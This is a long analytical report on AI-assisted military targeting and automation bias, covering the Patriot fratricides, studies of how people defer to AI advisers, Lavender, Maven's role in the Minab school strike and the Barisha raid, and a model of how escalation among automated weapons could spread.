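After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a person to check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In early April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the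 batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the interceptor's own seeker homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White.

The step that commanders had added as a human check therefore set off the second accident. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), White's father, a former combat pilot, said much the same of the operators.

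US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights over the same 30 days, so Patriot units fired on about one friendly flight in 20,500. As with the vehicle alerts, even a very low rate of false alarms can account for a large share of the shots when real targets are rare.

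The automation also worked as intended. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the panel counted eight definite successes and one probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control directly, and the panel accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system. It objected to running Patriot that way when friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. People also made mistakes that didn't involve Patriot's automation. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

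After the second shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. The British recommended changing the Tornado so that the crew would get a cockpit warning if the aircraft's identification equipment failed.

The US Army later added more oversight of firing decisions, put similar incidents into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. In a 2006 test of revised software, mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", although Hawley also found that the crews had been poorly prepared.

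Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long periods when nothing unusual is happening. He also thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

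Other services may organise similar technology differently. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that choices about training, doctrine and procedure can build automation bias into an organisation, and that accidents remain possible even where an organisation works to prevent them. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that in December 2024 the USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier.

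### Testing reviewers with pictures of aircraft

Accidents can show how reviewers fail, but not how often. To measure that, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a simple identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In some rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

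Participants who got advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of a change varied with the participant's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated the chance at 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those with a modest background and 16% for those at the top. They read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

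But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The figures combine people who abandoned a right answer with people who corrected a wrong one, so they measure deference to the machine more than bias. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since the average score in five practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden was 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separated the two kinds of change. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. Their main comparison included only advice from the AI and only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

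| AI advice in the easier rounds | West Point cadets | Young, university-educated public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

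The rejection figures are harder to interpret because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone who already had the right answer and kept it therefore seems to count as rejecting correct advice. The number of trials supports this reading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it can't have left out many in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and her co-authors warn that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

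The result on wrong advice is more reliable. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they probably had more right answers to give up when the advice was wrong, yet they gave up fewer.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in AI and military decision-making may explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the cadets also differed from the public sample in nationality and survey year. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI and practice scores, so a short course on how AI works might not reproduce it.

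Cadets took account of how well the adviser had been tested, which any army could tell its crews. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described it as extensively tested, but only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The Army had found in tests before 2003 that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley this information never reached crews' training. If training did help the cadets resist bad advice, there is no sign in the study that it also made them readier to accept good advice. That may need separate exercises.

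The task also left out some of the hardest parts of reviewing. Every participant looked at every aircraft, so nobody could make an error of omission, as a Maven user might. The advice was also wrong far more often than a useful military system's would be, and rare errors may be harder to catch. A 2016 review that Kahn and her co-authors quote found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just approved 300 good recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of human-AI teams in which even experts often struggled to recognise an AI's mistakes and recover from them.

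### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets well before a war starts. If one reviewer spent 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 500 hours, which 63 people could do in an eight-hour shift.

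The number of reviewers matters as much as the pace of the strikes, and armies value Maven partly because it needs few people. At the 1,000 decisions an hour that Army leaders hoped for, each soldier in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision if they did nothing else.

The number of mistakes that get through depends on how many recommendations the machine makes, what share of them are wrong, and what share of the wrong ones reviewers catch. Suppose 5% are wrong.

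| Recommendations | Wrong | Errors left if reviewers catch 80% | Errors left if reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 13,000 | 650 | 130 | 520 |

The last row matches the number of targets that US forces struck in 38 days, but the percentages are invented. The Pentagon has not published real ones.

If a system makes 100 recommendations a day, five of them wrong, and reviewers catch four of the five, one error a day gets through. At 1,000 recommendations a day, with the software and reviewers as good as before, ten would get through. To keep it to one, reviewers would have to catch 49 of the 50 errors, probably with less time for each recommendation. If stricter reviewers also rejected a tenth of the 950 correct recommendations, they would lose 95 genuine targets, some of which might be missile launchers that fire the next day.

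More time would not help reviewers catch every error. A reviewer who checks a target against the same out-of-date record that produced it will approve it whether the review takes 20 seconds or an hour. This may have happened with the school at Minab.

### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to pick out people as targets in Gaza. They also shared their material with the Guardian, according to Fortune (2024). Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI* that the system identified 37,000 potential targets.

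Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a source who said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp", usually spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. According to the piece, they did this even though the military knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

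At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This figure doesn't measure how many of them Israeli forces attacked. Checking a target's sex would catch an error only if Lavender had marked a woman, so it would miss every male civilian marked by mistake.

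The Israeli military disputes this account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that the military says the computer's data are only advisory and people still make the key decisions. It did not deny that Lavender exists. Kahn and her co-authors also think the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required before a strike.

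If they are right, commanders knowingly accepted the risk of most of Lavender's known errors, so those errors were not miscalculations in the sense used here. More careful reviewers lower down could not have changed that policy, although they might have spared some of the people it put at risk. Kahn and her co-authors make a similar point about senior officers who write procedures telling soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. The fault then lies with those officers, and testing individual soldiers for automation bias would not reveal it.

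### When approval is not control

Since 2012, US policy has required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Air defence has long had a similar rule, called positive human control. Hawley says nobody ever defined it clearly and it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

Campaigners want a stricter standard. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes more than a decade of work on what happens when decisions to use force lack "meaningful human control".

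On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She also questioned whether someone supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation before it did harm. Another witness, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, said that faster targeting can make it hard to establish whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike.

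The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from research institutes, a university and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon, so their testimony gives one side of an argument. Mysyshyn's description fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew could have held fire but had at most a minute to decide and no second source of information. The description fits less well when a staff has had weeks to check a fixed target against several kinds of intelligence.

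Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to consider how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. Approval records alone would not show whether a reviewer catches mistakes. A reviewer who approves 999 of 1,000 recommendations may be working with an excellent system or may have stopped reading them. Someone would have to check what the strikes hit to find out.

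## What have recent wars shown about AI-assisted targeting?

Journalists, casualty researchers and UN investigators have checked what US forces hit in a few of the strikes that involved Maven. The best documented of these strikes hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Outsiders have established much about the site and the victims, but it is less certain how the US military chose the target, because most of that information comes from preliminary findings and anonymous officials.

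The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The investigation seems to have been nearly complete for months. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to a CNN story on KEYT's website. On 19 May Admiral Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In a July letter, senators set a deadline of 20 July for the full report and a public version (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ruled out publication before the elections on 3 November.

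### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the compound's outer wall. By October 2016, a new wall separated it from the base, and it had three entrances of its own with no military checkpoint. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

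US databases kept listing the building as a military site. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the US military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

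The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, its age does not fully explain the mistake. A photograph from 2019 should have shown the wall and the football pitch, but someone had to look at it and check whether the database entry was still correct.

Other checks could have caught the error later. Military lawyers scrutinise the target list, and people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Analysts can also test the intelligence behind a target, an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command, which runs US operations in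 the Middle East, carried it out for Minab.

The Pentagon's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site before the launch. Torpey reports that their teams had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. TribLIVE reports that a Central Command spokesman denied the figure of one but gave no other. It also quotes a former official who said that work had stopped on updating the no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack.

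On the morning of 28 February, staff at the school learned that Tehran was under attack. At about 11:00 they began calling parents to come and collect their children. Many pupils were still waiting when the first missiles reached the area about 20 minutes later. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

Minab's prosecutor puts the death toll at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and an unborn child. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the U.N. investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Searchers never found any remains of three other pupils, which may explain the higher count of children. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths, also counted at least 157. Iranian officials have given a figure above 175, according to a Reuters story in Al-Monitor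 (2026). Of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count, 73 were boys, although many news stories say the school was for girls.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Cooper told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), President Trump first blamed Iran, later said that "nobody did that on purpose", and then told reporters he did not think it was the United States.

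In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to the mission's report, as summarised in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026), the United States did not meet its duty to take every practical step to confirm that the school was a military target. The mission asked US officials for information and got no reply. According to Crust News, the State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

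The mission also concluded that US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The Minab strike was a miscalculation in the basic sense that it rested on a false belief about what the building was. But an officer who knows that many records are years out of date and fires without checking also knowingly accepts a risk, much as Israeli commanders reportedly did with Lavender's error rate. Updating the database would correct the false belief, but it would do little about officers' willingness to fire on unchecked records.

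### The dispute over AI's part

Early accounts mostly attributed the error to causes other than AI. On 11 March officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human mistake in war. The Washington Post's reporting, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, pointed to an intelligence error on the target list.

A week later, Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, went further. They said that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and could have prevented it. The compound was a fixed site on a list that US staff had built up over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite pictures of the same place and mark what has changed. An internet search would also have revealed the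 school, which appeared even in Iranian business listings. The argument is persuasive about what software could do, but the officers could not say whether anyone had asked for a computer comparison at Minab, and software could have caught the error only if someone had run it on the target list.

Baker (2026) argued in *Kill Chain* that the public was debating the wrong software. Much of the coverage in March was about whether Claude, the chatbot inside Maven, had chosen the school, and hardly anyone asked about Maven itself.

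Bloomberg's September investigation, which Torpey summarises, attributes a larger role to Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review said that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software, expecting it to flag outdated records and contradictions in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. The officials listed the overreliance as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and outdated imagery.

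If they are right, this was an unusual kind of automation bias. Staff seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although the software could not give such a warning.

Three of CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". If so, people disregarded a machine's warnings rather than trusting it too much. The accounts could both be true if the alerts appeared in one program and people trusted another too much, or if different people made each mistake. The unpublished inquiry may show which explanation is right.

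Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for what goes into Maven. This is probably an accurate description of the contract, but it matters less to how the mistake happened, because a program that ranks a seven-year-old record beside a fresh one affects how the user sees both. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies.

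People have made almost the same mistake without any AI. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office nearby but had the wrong address for it, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at the site it had left three years earlier. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and raised his concerns with colleagues beforehand, but the strike went ahead. At Minab, too, a database was out of date and an analyst's doubts did not reach the right people.

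This kind of error can therefore happen without AI, and no published evidence suggests that AI created the false record. The record was wrong years before Maven was used on the target list because it had not been updated as conditions changed. Classifiers fail under distribution shift for the same reason. The software probably moved the error through review faster, when reviewers had less time and fewer colleagues to check it and may have thought the software was doing the checking. How much this mattered depends on whether a slower, better-staffed review would have found the school. It might not have, since earlier reviewers had passed the building several times.

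### The car at Barisha

Maven's role is clearer in a much smaller case. On the night of the US raid against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in October 2019, three men were driving home through the Syrian village of Barisha after a day's work at an olive press. They were about 300 metres from the raid.

Most American cameras were pointing at Baghdadi's compound, and the people watching the feeds missed a vehicle. Maven detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, reports that helicopters then killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

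The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was in it and what they meant to do, which the detection could not reveal. The commander had reasons to worry about a car near the raid, since Islamic State often used car bombs, and one at that distance could have reached the compound in well under a minute. But a car in a village at night is much more likely to hold villagers than attackers, however well the software recognises cars.

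The three men might well have got home if Maven had performed as badly as the human observers. A more sensitive detector flags more people to a commander as possible threats. This saves lives when it finds an attacker whom everyone missed, but leads to civilian deaths when nobody can tell the additional civilians from the additional attackers. Developers usually measure how accurately a system detects vehicles, which doesn't show which of these outcomes is more common.

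The US military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, it opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only this year, in Katrina Manson's book on the project. The case is a rare look at one detection by an early version of Maven, but a single case can't show how often such things happened.

### Somalia, where two things changed at once

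Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Its developers had trained some of the first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the work of fitting Maven into operations, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* is The Intercept's headline for the same investigation. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven was introduced, but this does not show that Maven caused the increase. Shabibi also found no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair challenge to the advocates who had said it would.

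President Obama's guidance required US forces in places like Somalia to have near certainty that a strike would kill no civilians. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which let commanders attack under looser standards and without Washington's approval for each strike. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

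More strikes would normally kill more civilians, whether or not an algorithm helped find the targets. For example, if 20 strikes kill ten civilians in one year and 60 strikes kill 18 in the next, deaths rise by 80% but deaths per strike fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A supporter of the new software could call the lower rate a success.

Dividing deaths by the number of strikes doesn't isolate the software's effect, because looser rules also change which strikes take place. Commanders can now attack a house they would have left alone when they needed near certainty. Deaths per strike could therefore rise even if the software prevented some mistakes, or fall because the extra strikes hit fighters in open country.

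A researcher could compare the months in 2017 when the looser rules applied but Maven had not yet arrived with 2018, when both were in place. The test would be weak because there were at most 35 strikes to use from 2017, the fighting moved around, and units were still learning to work under the new rules. The Pentagon also has not disclosed which strikes Maven aided.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. In March 2019 Africa Command still insisted that its strikes in Somalia had killed no civilians. A month later it acknowledged that a 2018 strike had killed two civilians. Outside groups depend on witness accounts and local reports, which are hard to collect and verify in areas controlled by al-Shabaab, the armed group US forces were fighting.

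### Strike counts and Iran's will to fight

The mistakes at Minab and Barisha each concerned a single building or car. In the war on Iran, leaders may have made a much larger mistake by taking the speed of the bombing as a sign that they were winning.

Nine months on, the results look poor. The opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son took over. O'Connor reports that Iran continues to strike US forces in the region and the few tankers that still try to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran was still fighting in July when, according to the news site Axios, Cooper told the White House and the Pentagon that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets.

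Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told O'Connor that military staff use the targeting systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether more and faster strikes bring victory. In his view, leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised.

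Such a mistake would be the leaders' misjudgment of what will follow, not a fault in Maven. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do. Satellite images can show that a radar station is gone, but not whether the people who ran it, or the government they serve, are closer to giving up.

A count of targets also doesn't show how much each one matters. Suppose planners rank 13,000 targets by importance, and the target ranked k is worth 1/k as much as the first. The first 1,000 then hold about 74% of the total value. The other 12,000 hold only 26% of the value, but a chart of targets struck would make them look like 92% of the progress.

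An army also needs better evidence to strike less important targets. If it loses nothing by waiting, an army that requires 95% certainty to fire at an important target should require 99.5% for one worth a tenth as much, because a mistake does the same harm. If it works quickly down its target list without raising its standard of proof, it will take more and more risks that its own values do not justify.

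Strikes can also strengthen an enemy's resolve, which a strike count doesn't measure either. In March, the players of Iran's national football team held up pink and purple school backpacks before a match in memory of the children of Minab. In August, Iran's foreign minister attended the opening of an exhibition about the school. These events suggest that Iran's government found the strike useful for rallying support, though they don't show how long Iran will fight.

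It is much harder to show that AI led anyone to misjudge Iran's will, because a confident government might have expected a quick victory even without Maven. Leaders have misjudged their enemies' will with every generation of bombing. Robert Pape, an American political scientist, argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that air campaigns seldom force a government to give in by hurting its people or killing its leaders, and tend to work when they defeat its military plans. O'Connor notes that American commanders also ran short of targets in Korea and Afghanistan, and US staff counted enemy dead in Vietnam with much the same result.

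Feldstein's account is one expert's interpretation, made after the war had gone badly. Planning papers from before 28 February would be better evidence, but none are public. If the planners predicted that Iran would give in once US forces had hit a certain number of targets, and relied on Maven's pace to reach that number, then rapid targeting contributed to the misjudgement. If they expected the death of Khamenei to end the war, the number of targets had little to do with the misjudgement.

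### Whether anyone checks the results

Larry Lewis has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, and founded a centre on military AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation. He thinks the argument over whether a person or a machine decides misses the biggest risk, which he said concerns "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

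His point implies that the number of wrong strikes before the first correction equals the number of strikes per day, times the share that rest on the false assumption, times the number of days before someone notices. Suppose 1% of records are out of date and US forces strike 340 targets a day, about the average for the first 38 days in Iran. If nobody notices for 30 days, about 102 strikes will hit sites that have changed since they were recorded. At 34 strikes a day, the number would be about ten. To keep it that low at 340 strikes a day, the force would have to discover the problem within three days.

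An army that strikes ten times as fast has to check its results ten times as fast to keep the number of such errors from rising. The same is true of an army that uses no AI, which is why Lewis puts less weight on who makes the decision.

There is little sign that the military quickly reviewed what went wrong at Minab. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. Yet in July, according to Crust News, CNN reported that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review. An official told CNN that Central Command had "locked down the investigation" and blocked others from looking into it. If other entries in the same database were just as old, the staff who maintain it would have needed the findings in March, while the bombing was still going on.

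Lewis also says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Palantir's new feature is consistent with this, since it came after the strike, and it suggests that the obstacle was not technical.

### What would show that AI protects civilians?

The case that AI can protect civilians is reasonable. Software can recheck every record on a list of thousands, which no staff has time to do, and it doesn't miss things out of boredom. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for human review. Maven detected the shepherd in the drone footage long before an analyst did. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over driverless cars, which have had some horrific accidents but, he writes, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers.

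None of these examples includes a count of lives saved. The shepherd example rests on a single piece of footage, and the account of anomalies caught by Palantir's feature includes no number or independent check. For cars, police record fatal crashes and companies record the distance their cars drive, so researchers can calculate a fatal crash rate for each kind of driver. For strikes, the Pentagon publishes neither a reliable count of civilian deaths nor a list of the strikes that involved AI.

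A fair comparison would set strikes with the software against strikes without it, under the same rules, in similar places and against similar kinds of target. The simplest way is to give units the software in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. People who did not know which units had the software would count the dead, using outside reports as well as the military's own. They would have to publish both total deaths and deaths per strike, because software that halved deaths per strike would still lead to five times as many deaths if it let an army strike ten times as often.

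Showing that targeting software reduces civilian harm could take data on hundreds or thousands of strikes. Suppose one strike in 10 harms civilians and the software cuts that to one in 20. Researchers would need about 430 strikes with the software and 430 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. Africa Command counted 145 strikes in Somalia over three years, so even a well-designed comparison there would probably have missed an effect of that size. If harm fell from one strike in 100 to one in 200, each group would need nearly 4,700 strikes.

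The war in Iran involved enough strikes to study the effect of AI-assisted targeting, but there was no usable comparison group. The AI system Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Any strikes made without it were probably unusual in other ways too, so comparing the two groups would not isolate Maven's effect.

Researchers could more easily test the claim that AI would have found the school by drawing a random sample of sites from the target list as it stood on 27 February. One team would re-examine the sites with software and another without it. Both would use only the pictures and records available on that day, and each would mark the entries it thought were out of date. Investigators would then establish what had stood at each site. They would also have to count false warnings, because a program that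 flagged every site would catch the school in Minab without helping anyone tell which entries were out of date.

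## How could fast automated systems turn one error into a wider war?

The error at Minab happened in a war already under way. In a crisis that has not yet become a war, a mistaken shot could start the fighting if both sides run automated defences. The other side's sensors would register the shot as a real attack, and the two systems might exchange many more before anyone in either capital had heard of the first.

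### From a false reading to an exchange of fire

In a hypothetical case, two rival navies, Blue and Red, patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. A Blue boat's software classifies a drifting fishing buoy as a torpedo from a nearby Red boat. The Blue boat is in automatic mode, so it fires at the Red one. Red's software detects the shot, classifies it as the start of an attack, returns fire and alerts every Red boat in range. More Blue boats detect that fire and respond. If each exchange takes five seconds, there will be 36 exchanges in the three minutes an officer ashore might need to find the recording of the buoy.

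The first reading in this chain was false, but every later one was accurate because someone really was shooting. More accurate software on the other boats would therefore not have stopped the exchange.

Whether a mistaken shot leads to a wider exchange depends on r, the average number of further shots that each shot provokes. If r is below 1, the exchange tends to die out after an average of 1/(1 − r) shots in all, which is two shots if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the exchange tends to grow until the boats run out of ammunition. If r is 1.2, they will fire about 48 shots on average in the first minute. A small change in how readily the boats fire back can therefore turn a single mistake into a battle.

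Speed also matters when people make the final decision. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that decision-support systems can push leaders to react faster, and that recommendations nobody can explain may bias them towards acting. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have little time to react, because missiles between them travel a short distance.

An outsider could also plant the first false reading. Cold War strategists feared a "catalytic" nuclear war, in which a third country deliberately provokes two others into fighting. It never happened, but the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* argues that digital technology is making it more plausible.

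### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

SIPRI defines escalation as accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised action. The shot fired because of the buoy is an example. Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not expect the act to escalate the conflict. This usually happens because the act crosses a line that the rival cares about.

Suppose Blue's commander, on the advice of a decision-support system, destroys some Red missile launchers that threaten his ships. The software identified the launchers correctly, and he meant to hit them. But if the launchers can fire either conventional or nuclear missiles, as Russia's Iskander can, Red's leaders may conclude that Blue has begun to destroy their nuclear forces. The commander misjudged how Red would respond, so better image recognition would not have helped him, and it might have made things worse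 by finding more launchers.

The same overlap exists in space. SIPRI notes that American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. A cyberattack meant to blind a rival's conventional forces could look like an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

AI may add to the pressure to escalate even when no one has fired. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how drones, seabed sensors and software that combines their data could track mobile launchers and submarines. Nuclear states rely on these launchers and submarines for a second strike, which is retaliation after a nuclear attack. A government that thinks a rival can find them may feel it has to fire first.

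### Rare errors and many encounters

A fault too rare to show up in testing can still be likely to occur in use. Suppose an automated boat makes a false response in one encounter out of 10,000. The chance of at least one false response in n encounters is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Encounters | Chance of at least one false response |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
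| 50,000 | 99% |

If 200 boats each met a rival craft once a day, they would have 5,000 encounters in 25 days. To keep the chance of a false response over that period to 1%, the navy would need an error rate of about one in 500,000 encounters.

The invented rate is plausible. In 2003 Patriot units fired on about one friendly flight in 20,500, and many of the flights in that count probably never came near a battery.

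The formula assumes that errors are independent. Boats with the same software may all fail in the same odd weather, which would concentrate many false shots on fewer days. Most false responses would not start a war. If one in 20 set off a wider fight, the chance of such a fight over 5,000 encounters would be about 2.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to human crews, who may well make more mistakes per encounter. But automation can increase the number of encounters, because uncrewed boats are cheap enough to buy in the hundreds, and it leaves people less time to correct a mistake.

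### The flash crash of 2010

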